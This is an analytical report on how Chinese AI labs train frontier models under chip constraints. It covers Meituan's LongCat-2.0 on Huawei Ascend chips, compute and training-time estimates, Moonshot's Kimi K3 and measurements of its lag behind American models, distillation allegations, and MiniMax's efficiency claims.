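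Meituan's methods suggest that it used Huawei chips. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, lists fixes for errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. Meituan also wrote that its accelerators have much less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that the accelerators were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes each, because the 910C has 128 and the 950 has at least 112.

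Meituan could still have used the 910C, though, and xyzlabs writes in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that many observers think it did. The 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, so the memory would fit if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator. Meituan's superpods also contain up to 48 machines. With eight chips in each, that makes 384, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix system. One die of a 910C is as fast on paper as a 910B, so the choice hardly affects an estimate of the training time, but the number of finished chips would be 25,000 with the 910C rather than 50,000.

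If Meituan used 910Cs, its run is good evidence that engineers can train on Huawei's designs, but not that Chinese factories can supply enough chips, because the 910C depends heavily on foreign dies and memory.

### A month on 50,000 chips

Meituan's figures are enough to estimate the training compute with the usual rule of six operations per token for each active parameter. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that the model performs with the parameter, and about four go into working out how the parameter should change. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

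$$C \approx 6ND = 6\times 48\text{ billion}\times 35\text{ trillion}\approx 1.0\times10^{25}$$

The formula leaves out attention (the step in which a model compares tokens with one another) and some smaller tasks, so Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If LongCat used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, it would need 33 times as many operations.

The time this takes is

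$$t=\frac{C}{n\,P\,u\,a}$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $P$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the utilization and $a$ the share of the time in which the cluster makes progress.

| Input | Value | Disclosed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 48 billion on average | disclosed |
| Tokens | more than 35 trillion | disclosed |
| Chips | more than 50,000 | disclosed |
| Peak speed per chip | 376 trillion operations per second | assumed, from the 910B at 16 bits |
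| Utilization | 30% | assumed, from an earlier Huawei run |
| Share of time making progress | 40–75% | assumed |

At 30 percent utilization, one chip performs about 9.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. The run takes just over a million chip-days, or 21 days on 50,000 chips, if no time is lost. Cunningham's base case allows for lost time and comes to 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days, which means the cluster makes progress about 63 percent of the time. The table shows how the number of days depends on the two efficiency assumptions.

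| Utilization | No lost time | Progress 75% of the time | Progress 63% of the time | Progress 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 days | 28 days | 33 days | 52 days |
| 15% | 41 days | 55 days | 66 days | 103 days |

If utilization were half as high, every figure would double. Meituan could still have finished in a little over two months, so the claim doesn't depend on Huawei's chips being very efficient.

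Meituan's other figures suggest that the run took slightly longer than the base case. 杨 reports a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take up to five weeks. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post by the browser company Tabbit, gives the duration as more than a month. An early version of the model card put the work at "millions of accelerator-hours", while a later version, which Nugraha quotes, has "millions of accelerator-days". Days fit much better, because two million accelerator-days, the least that "millions" can mean, would take 50,000 chips 40 days.

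At a trillion tokens a day, each chip performs 67 trillion useful operations per second, which is a utilization of 18 percent of a 910B's peak. xyzlabs cites a Chinese article that puts utilization at over 30 percent. Both figures can be right if the cluster lost about 40 percent of its time to failures and restarts. But if the "steady" rate of a trillion tokens a day describes days without failures, utilization was closer to 18 percent.

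Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost the same number of operations as LongCat-2.0, which would take about 8.2 million H800 hours at the speed of the V3 run. Meituan used 50,000 chips for five weeks, or 42 million chip-hours, so it needed about five of its accelerators to match one H800. The H800's peak 16-bit speed is only 2.6 times as high. DeepSeek got more out of the H800 partly by training in 8 bits, which Huawei's older chips can't do. By peak speed, Meituan's 50,000 accelerators equal about 19,000 H100e, close to the 20,000 that DeepSeek's founder said his lab had in May.

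All these numbers cover only the final run. Cunningham estimates that such runs take up to a fifth of a project's compute. If this one took a fifth, the whole project used 8.5 million chip-days, enough to occupy the cluster for nearly six months. Meituan hasn't disclosed how many experiments it ran, or on which chips.

### Fitting the model into small memories

Memory was the main bottleneck. LongCat's parameters take up 3.55 terabytes at 16 bits each, so storing one copy requires 56 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times as much memory, because the chips also store a correction for every parameter and a running record of past corrections.

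Meituan therefore divided the work between chips in six ways, most of which other large labs also use:

- **Data:** groups of chips train copies of the model on different text and then combine their corrections.
- **Stages:** different chips hold different layers, and the data passes from one group to the next.
- **Tables of numbers:** several chips share one large multiplication within a layer.
- **Experts:** each chip holds only some of the model's experts.
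- **Context:** several chips process parts of the same long text.
- **Embeddings:** chips share the table that turns tokens into numbers.

The last method was Meituan's own addition. LongCat's embedding table has 135 billion parameters because it stores entries for recurring sequences of up to five tokens as well as single tokens. Looking up an entry takes hardly any arithmetic, so the table makes the model larger without making it much slower to train. According to xyzlabs, Meituan had found that adding another 135 billion parameters as experts barely improved the model.

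Dividing the work saves memory but creates traffic between chips. Meituan kept as much of this traffic as it could within superpods, where all the machines connect directly, and says this raised training speed by about 30 percent. LongCat-2.0 also reuses a design from the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which gives each layer a second path so that chips can keep computing while data travels to the experts and back. LongCat-Flash also introduced "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The model can send easy tokens to them and do more computation on hard ones, which is why LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token.

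Where memory was still short, Meituan had its chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This takes extra computing power, which the chips are also short of. Their small memory is one reason to expect them to reach a lower share of their peak speed than an H800 does.

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. In ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses a small component called an indexer to pick out the earlier tokens that matter, but the indexer still has to score every pair. Meituan changed the indexer to share one set of choices between two neighbouring layers and to favour tokens that sit next to each other in memory, which a chip can read faster. For some very long texts, Meituan's indexer first scores whole blocks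 of tokens, then looks for individual tokens only within the highest-scoring blocks.

Sparse attention probably contributed less to training the model than the division of work did. Meituan used million-token texts for only hundreds of billions of the 35 trillion training tokens, a few percent at most. Sparse attention saves more when customers use the model on long documents or large programs.

### Keeping 50,000 chips running

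With so many chips, failures are frequent. Suppose that each chip, together with its connections, fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 50,000 chips then has a failure about every 53 minutes. If recovery and repeated work take 20 minutes after each failure, the cluster makes progress 72 percent of the time. Cutting the failure rate by 70 percent would raise this to 90 percent. These failure rates are illustrative, but 杨 reports that Meituan did cut daily failures by over 70 percent, using automatic recovery and software that lets a run continue with fewer or more chips.

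Silent errors are harder to deal with. A faulty chip may keep working but flip a bit and produce a wrong number, which spreads to every other chip. Engineers can look for such errors by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. But the results normally differ slightly even on healthy chips, because the order in which a chip adds numbers varies and affects rounding. Meituan rewrote its programs to use a fixed order, so that any difference indicates a fault. It also changed how the chips add long lists of numbers to reduce rounding error.

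Meituan claims that these and other changes raised training speed by more than 35 percent over a simple version of its code. 杨 also credits Meituan's team with a 1.5-fold gain in utilization, but Cunningham attributes both that gain and the 70 percent cut in failures to Huawei. The two companies may have worked on these improvements together. Neither has published the baseline figures, and a very unreliable system can improve a lot and still be less reliable than Nvidia's.

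Meituan also had more time to prepare than DeepSeek. It had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王's *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. DeepSeek was trying to switch within months, for a model it wanted to release soon.

### A competent model, but not a leading one

LongCat is strong at programming, by Meituan's own tests. It scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which tests how well models fix problems in real software. That is just above the 58.6 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well below the 69.2 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan took most of its rivals' scores from their own reports, so the test conditions varied. Fortune (2026) judged that LongCat matched the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February, which would put it four or five months behind at its launch.

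Independent tests place LongCat lower, according to Cunningham, near Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small and cheap models. Developers used a preview of LongCat heavily on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but Nugraha notes that the preview was free at the time. The users whose comments Nugraha collected disagree sharply about the model, though several praise its ability to follow a long plan and few praise its reasoning.

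The chips do not obviously explain LongCat's low ranking. An Ascend that calculates correctly should produce much the same model as an Nvidia chip, only more slowly, and LongCat received about as much training compute as V4-Pro. A difference between these two models would therefore have to come mostly from their design, data and post-training, but Meituan left V4-Pro out of its comparison. An experienced team helps with all three. Meituan's team has existed only since 2023 and released its first model in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. But a lab also improves its data and methods by running experiments, so a shortage of chips could still have held the team back before the final run began.

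### CUDA, CANN and the cost of moving

Most AI researchers rarely write code for a particular chip. They describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which runs each step with a kernel, a small program tuned for the hardware. For Nvidia's chips, CUDA includes the kernels and the tools for building and debugging them. Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which includes a compiler, a collection of kernels and HCCL, the communication software that Meituan had to repair.

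Most of the kernels for a standard model already exist on both platforms. But a lab that invents a new kind of attention has to write its own, and kernels written for CUDA don't run on an Ascend. Translating them line by line is rarely enough, because a method that suits one chip can be slow on another. The 910C, for example, multiplies large tables of numbers well but is weaker at simpler operations on lists of numbers. When the state-owned operator China Telecom trained a model on the 910C, its engineers and Huawei's changed both the training software and the model's design to suit the chip. This raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

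How much time and money a lab needs to move to Ascends depends on how much of its own code it has. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives one researcher's estimate that the move adds at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense. For a widely used open model, a few developers may need only several extra weeks, while a difficult case could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year. These are rough estimates from people in the industry, and a project that starts on Ascends may avoid some of the added time and expense.

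A company like Meituan can easily afford five or more engineer-years, but few people can tune software for Ascends, and those who can might otherwise be improving the next model. Their work is also worth more on weak chips. The speed of a training run depends on $n \times P \times u \times a$, so engineers who raise utilization from 20 to 30 percent on 50,000 chips speed up training as much as adding 25,000 chips would. Labs that use Nvidia's chips need such people too, but Nvidia and thousands of other developers have already done much of the work for them.

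A shortage of good chips can therefore look like a shortage of engineers. A lab using Ascend chips may miss deadlines that the same staff would have met on Nvidia chips, because they can't get the software to work, as happened with DeepSeek's R2. More engineers would help such a lab, but access to Nvidia's H200s would help sooner.

MiniMax is a recent example of engineers making up for scarce compute. On 6 December 2026 its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. His team had redesigned the system from the model's architecture down to the hardware, and he claimed a 55-fold gain in efficiency within two months. Chi and Xu don't report how MiniMax measured this, and the figure is too large to take as a general gain in training speed.

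### Will AI-written code make the move cheaper?

AI models that write code could do much of this work. Rewriting a kernel suits them because a computer can check the result. The new version has to give the same numbers as the old one, within rounding, and a test on a single chip measures its speed. A model can try hundreds of versions overnight. If this works well, the difficult case might need two or three engineers instead of ten, and Nvidia's advantage in software would shrink much faster than its advantage in hardware.

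The argument is weaker for the problems that took Meituan's team so much effort. A fault that appears only when tens of thousands of chips work together can't be reproduced on one chip, and each attempt to fix it ties up an expensive cluster. Someone also has to notice a wrong number before a program can correct it. CANN has less documentation and fewer examples than CUDA, so a coding model has less to learn from. Automated coding will probably reduce the cost of moving finished models before it reduces the cost of very large training runs.

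Adapting models to Chinese chips is also getting easier because labs can reuse each other's work. When Meituan released LongCat's parameters in July, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their chips could run it, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a shared software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt a new model to 12 types of chip within a day. But neither example involves a large training run, which is much harder than running a finished model.

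### Other models trained on Chinese chips

A developer can call a model "trained on Chinese chips" even if it used them for only one stage of training. The table compares LongCat with the other main examples.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Stages on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | about 6,000 Ascends | pre-training |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu | Ascends | all training, for an image generator |
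| V4-Pro | DeepSeek; post-training by a Huawei-led team | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | post-training only |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | over 50,000, probably Ascends | all training, and inference |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | not named | pre-training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | all training, and inference |

The 30 percent utilization in Cunningham's estimate comes from Pangu Ultra. Huawei's engineers tuned that run, and Huawei had an incentive to present its chips well, so other companies may find the figure hard to reach. Meituan's cluster was also about eight times as large, which makes high utilization harder to achieve. Zhipu's GLM-Image is a less demanding case because image generators of its kind are far smaller than leading language models.

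The model most similar to LongCat-2.0 is Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom released in early December. It has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token, so it needs roughly a third as much arithmetic per token as LongCat-2.0. China Telecom trained it with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, so it didn't rely on an American framework either. In late November, China Telecom streamed the live status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips online for three days. That is more than Meituan has shown, although a video of a control panel doesn't show how much useful work the chips were doing.

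In mid-June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat appeared two weeks later, but its test results don't place it among China's best models, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has announced pre-training a model on domestic chips. Cunningham thinks both still reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training. A lab that competes on the quality of its next model has little reason to spend several extra months on engineering while it can still get enough Nvidia chips.

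## Moonshot's Kimi K3: staying close to the leaders with fewer chips

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It immediately beat the two strongest public American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Moonshot concedes in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails both overall.

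An improved version, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

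### Turning scores into months

Points on an index mean little by themselves, so analysts often convert them into time. They take a model's score and look up when a leading model first reached it. If $F(s)$ is the best score of any public closed model on date $s$, then on date $t$ a model with score $x$ has a lag of

$$\text{lag}(t)=t-\min\{s: F(s)\ge x\}$$

Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so analysts often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as a stand-in for the lag of Chinese models behind American ones.

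*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a second Artificial Analysis index, which keeps the same scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The leader on 3 December, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The measured lag depends on when it is measured. Fable 5.1 reached the score on 1 September. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers 52 days later and published the weights after 64 days, and since then the lag has grown by a day every day. A lab that releases a model every six months, each time two months behind, is on average five months behind.

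American labs also finish models before they release them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, in June. Counting from April would add about two months to the lag of any model that matches Fable 5. Chinese labs also need time between finishing a model and releasing it, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

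$$\text{lag in ability}=\text{public lag}+\text{American delay}-\text{Chinese delay}$$

A start-up that needs customers and investors has less reason to wait than a company that already leads, so the public figure is probably too low.

Amazon is one of the world's biggest spenders on AI hardware and faces no export controls, yet its model, Ergo, is three months further behind the leaders than Moonshot's K3. Raschka's listing gives Ergo 55 billion active parameters, about half as many as K3, so Amazon may have chosen to train a smaller model. Even so, access to chips was not enough to put Amazon ahead of Moonshot.

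### Three months or eight?

Other measurements put the lag at three to ten months. Epoch AI (2026) used its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking.

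| Measured by | Models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | general index | 4 |
| Mozilla | open-weight models | length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open-weight models | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open-weight models | private benchmarks | 8–10 |
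| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| AISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |

Most of the longer lags are on private tests or in hacking. A model may score higher on a well-known benchmark because its lab trained it for the test or because the questions leaked into its training data. Neither can easily happen when the questions are private.

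CAISI's test of V4-Pro shows how much this can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4-Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

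CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. CAISI then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese models, and measured the gap between them in months.

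CAISI picked its tests before it saw the results, so it is hard to accuse it of choosing ones that DeepSeek fails. However, it gave hacking and abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight each, and V4-Pro is weak in both. A lab that cares mainly about mathematics or science would see a much smaller gap. But in general ability, V4-Pro's gap seems closer to eight months than two. K3.1 Pro has had no comparable private test, and its three-month gap could also grow in one.

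Mozilla's figure comes from a different calculation. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

$$5.5\times\log_2 1.74\approx4.4\text{ months}$$

Open models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a follower that grows fast by learning from the leader would have to slow down as it caught up.

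### From Llama to Kimi

The American company Meta built the first open-weight models that came near the frontier. SemiAnalysis's account starts with Llama 2 in 2023, and by Raschka's measure Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier in 2024. Chinese labs then took the lead among open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index and puts DeepSeek's V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024. A month later, R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

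Epoch AI's average lag instead rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Chinese models are clearly much closer to the leaders than they were in late 2024, but most of the improvement came with R1, and it is harder to say whether the lag has shrunk since.

AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months by mid-2026. It warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months is consistent with that warning, though the two organizations used different tests.

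K3 also did badly at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

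K3.1 Pro's hacking scores would be a poor measure of Moonshot's ability, because the company removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights. According to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the removal lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers such frankness unusual for a model launch.

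### A small training run by American standards

K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, as for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The usual rule of thumb then gives

$$6\times104\text{ billion}\times35\text{ trillion}\approx2.2\times10^{25}$$

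operations for pre-training. Cunningham's own estimate is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵. The number of tokens matters more than this difference. With 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as Moonshot used for K2 in 2025, the total would be only 1.0 × 10²⁵, and with 50 trillion it would be 3.1 × 10²⁵.

At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 18.5 million H800 hours, or five and a half weeks on 20,000 H800s. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about seven weeks and 50,000 GB300s about five days. He expects the final run to have used at most a fifth of the whole project's compute. If it used a fifth, the project would have occupied 20,000 H800s for more than six months.

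Any comparison with American models is indirect. The 800-billion-parameter model that Liang described to DeepSeek's investors would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, seven times K3's estimated total. That estimate is less than a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

If the leaders' compute triples every year, a sevenfold shortfall corresponds to a lag of 1.8 years. K3's measured lag was about three months, and even the eight months that CAISI found for V4-Pro would be far shorter. Liang may have guessed too high, but something besides pre-training compute has probably made up for a year or more of that lag.

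The scores suggest where the smaller pre-training run still limits the model. PyTorchKR reports that K3.1 Pro almost matched Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 65.7 percent to 66.4. On HLE-Diamond, an exam of very hard expert questions, it scored 39.4 without tools, while a closed rival scored 65.8. A model with excellent post-training but a modest pre-training run would reason well and know less, as DeepSeek's V4-Flash does. But K3.1 Pro was also far behind at rebuilding whole programs, which depends less on knowledge, with 31.5 percent to 65.0.

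### Better design

Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. K2 had 32 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025), so its pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. K3 took about 7.3 times as many. With K2's design, Moonshot would have needed

$$7.3\times2.5\approx18$$

times K2's compute to get a model as good as K3. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of that 18-fold gain comes from extra compute and one third from efficiency. If K3 had no more training tokens than K2, the share from efficiency would rise to 44 percent. By Moonshot's own figures, then, its researchers made a large contribution in a year, but extra computing power probably made a larger one.

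Some of K3's efficiency comes from Kimi Delta Attention, a new kind of attention that Moonshot used in place of ordinary attention in most of the model's layers. Ordinary attention stores more data as the text gets longer. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers in each attention head (one of the units that compare tokens) and updates it as new tokens arrive, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it would fill that much memory after only 64 tokens. A fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a long document, which is presumably why Moonshot kept ordinary attention in the remaining layers.

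Moonshot also reduced the time chips spend idle. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and those experts are on different chips. If one chip gets 30 percent more tokens than the average, all the others are idle for 23 percent of the time while it finishes. Moonshot developed a method that gives every chip exactly the same amount of work.

This kind of engineering takes skilled people, but AI is starting to do some of it. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization. Moonshot tested this skill on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from another, unnamed company.

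Efficiency can explain why K3 is better than K2, but it explains why K3 is close to the leaders only if Moonshot is more efficient than they are. American labs also improve their methods, and they keep most of the details secret. If their efficiency also rose by a factor of 2.5 in the same year, Moonshot's new design only kept it from falling further behind.

K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence that Moonshot could use more chips. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave the same base model much more post-training compute and improved the system so that each increase in compute brought "stable, predictable returns". The model's score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Measured from each model's launch, Moonshot's lag fell from 84 days for K3 to 52 for K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot's description is accurate, its staff already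 know how to turn extra chips into a better model, as one would expect if compute is what limits the lab.

### Ideas that someone else has tested

Moonshot built its models partly on other people's work. K2 uses a form of attention similar to DeepSeek's. K2's optimizer, the rule for updating its parameters at each training step, is a modified version of Muon, a previously published method. K3 builds on both. A lab that starts from methods known to work can skip many failed experiments.

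Denain and Wu estimate that for each dollar spent on final training runs, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other research compute, while OpenAI spent $9.40. But they put Zhipu, also a follower, at $7.10, so following the leaders doesn't guarantee savings as large as MiniMax's.

Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length before it answers, but didn't publish its method. DeepSeek worked out its own and released R1 four months later. The work required excellent researchers, but they didn't have to find out for themselves whether the approach was worth pursuing.

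Borrowing from the leaders can keep a lab within a few months of them at low cost, but it can't put the lab ahead. It works best when the leaders release their models quickly, since rivals learn little from a model they can't use or read about. Yao Shunyu has complained that too few people in China take very risky bets on new ideas. That shortage would matter much more to a lab that had run out of things to copy.

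### Distillation

A lab can also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation. It sends tasks to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already done the reinforcement learning behind those answers, so the lab needs fewer chips and less of the human-labelled data that Liang said DeepSeek lacked.

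Distillation is cheap enough for post-training but not for pre-training. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens of its answers cost about $20,000. Buying 35 trillion tokens would cost $700 million, far more than the chips for K3's pre-training run.

In July 2026, the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. He also alleged that the company had access to GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 8 September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build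 competing models.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) also reported disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

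The Decoder sees K3's weak hacking scores as support for the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a model that had learned mainly from Claude's answers would be good at ordinary programming and much worse at exploiting software, as K3 is. But K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model in that field, and Chinese models have trailed in hacking since at least early 2025. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

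Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5 in training K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot had almost certainly finished pre-training by then, so it could have used Fable's answers only late in post-training. It had more time to learn from older Claude models, and more time to use Fable for K3.1 Pro, which came out more than four months after Fable 5. K3 also beat Fable on some of Moonshot's own tests, scoring 42 percent to Fable's 35 on SWE Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. K3 therefore can't be just a copy of Fable, but this doesn't rule out distillation, because further reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher.

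The US official's view therefore seems overstated for K3. Distillation could plausibly have saved Moonshot months of post-training, but it can't explain how the company trained a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Better evidence may come if American labs learn to block distillation. The Chinese lag should then grow, especially in coding and agent tasks, where a transcript of a stronger model's work is most useful.

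If distillation turns out to be important, a small lag is weaker evidence that Chinese labs have enough chips or unusually good staff, because they would be benefiting from American chips and researchers through the answers they collect. The GB300 allegation raises a similar problem. It doesn't change the estimate of K3's compute, which depends only on the model and its training data. But Cunningham estimates that 3,000 GB300s could do the pre-training in about 12 weeks. If K3 was trained that way, it would be weak evidence of what a lab can do with the chips it can legally buy.

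### MiniMax M4 and the limits of efficiency

MiniMax's M4 shows how far a lab will go to save compute. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model only half marks because of a lack of compute. He reported a 55-fold gain in efficiency, which Chi and Xu attribute partly to sparse attention that uses only about 0.2 percent of the data in its calculations. MiniMax also began to use solid-state drives directly in computation. They are much slower than high-bandwidth memory but far cheaper and easier to buy in China.

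How much this helps depends on the task. If attention originally takes a share $s$ of the work, and M4 does one five-hundredth as much of it, the model becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/500}$$

When attention is half of the work, the factor is 2. It reaches 55 only when attention is more than 98 percent of the work, which happens only with extremely long texts. The drives may add to the gain, but the improvement is probably much smaller for short questions.

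Yan, like Liang, had an interest in blaming chips, and he promised a stronger version of M4 soon. Still, few founders give their new flagship half marks on launch day. If his team had really become 55 times as efficient and still lacked compute, the efficiency gains had not made up for the shortage.

One reason is that rivals can adopt the same methods. Treat a lab's effective compute as its physical compute $C$ multiplied by its efficiency $A$. The American lead over a Chinese lab is then

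$$\frac{A_{\text{US}}}{A_{\text{CN}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{US}}}{C_{\text{CN}}}$$

Suppose a Chinese lab and an American lab start out equally efficient, and the American one has seven times as many chips. If a new method makes the Chinese lab 2.5 times as efficient, the American lead in effective computing power falls from 7 times to 2.8 times. Once the American lab adopts the method, its lead returns to 7 times, and both labs have better models. Moonshot has published the code for K3's attention, its balancing of experts and the system behind its reinforcement learning, so a rival might need only months to catch up in efficiency. American labs publish much less, so they can combine Moonshot's improvements with their own secret ones.

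Some savings are harder to transfer, because a method that makes up for slow links or small memories is less useful to a lab with Nvidia's best racks. A Chinese lab also doesn't always need to match the leader. If a customer only wants a model that can fix ordinary software bugs, making that model cheaper is a gain whatever American labs do.

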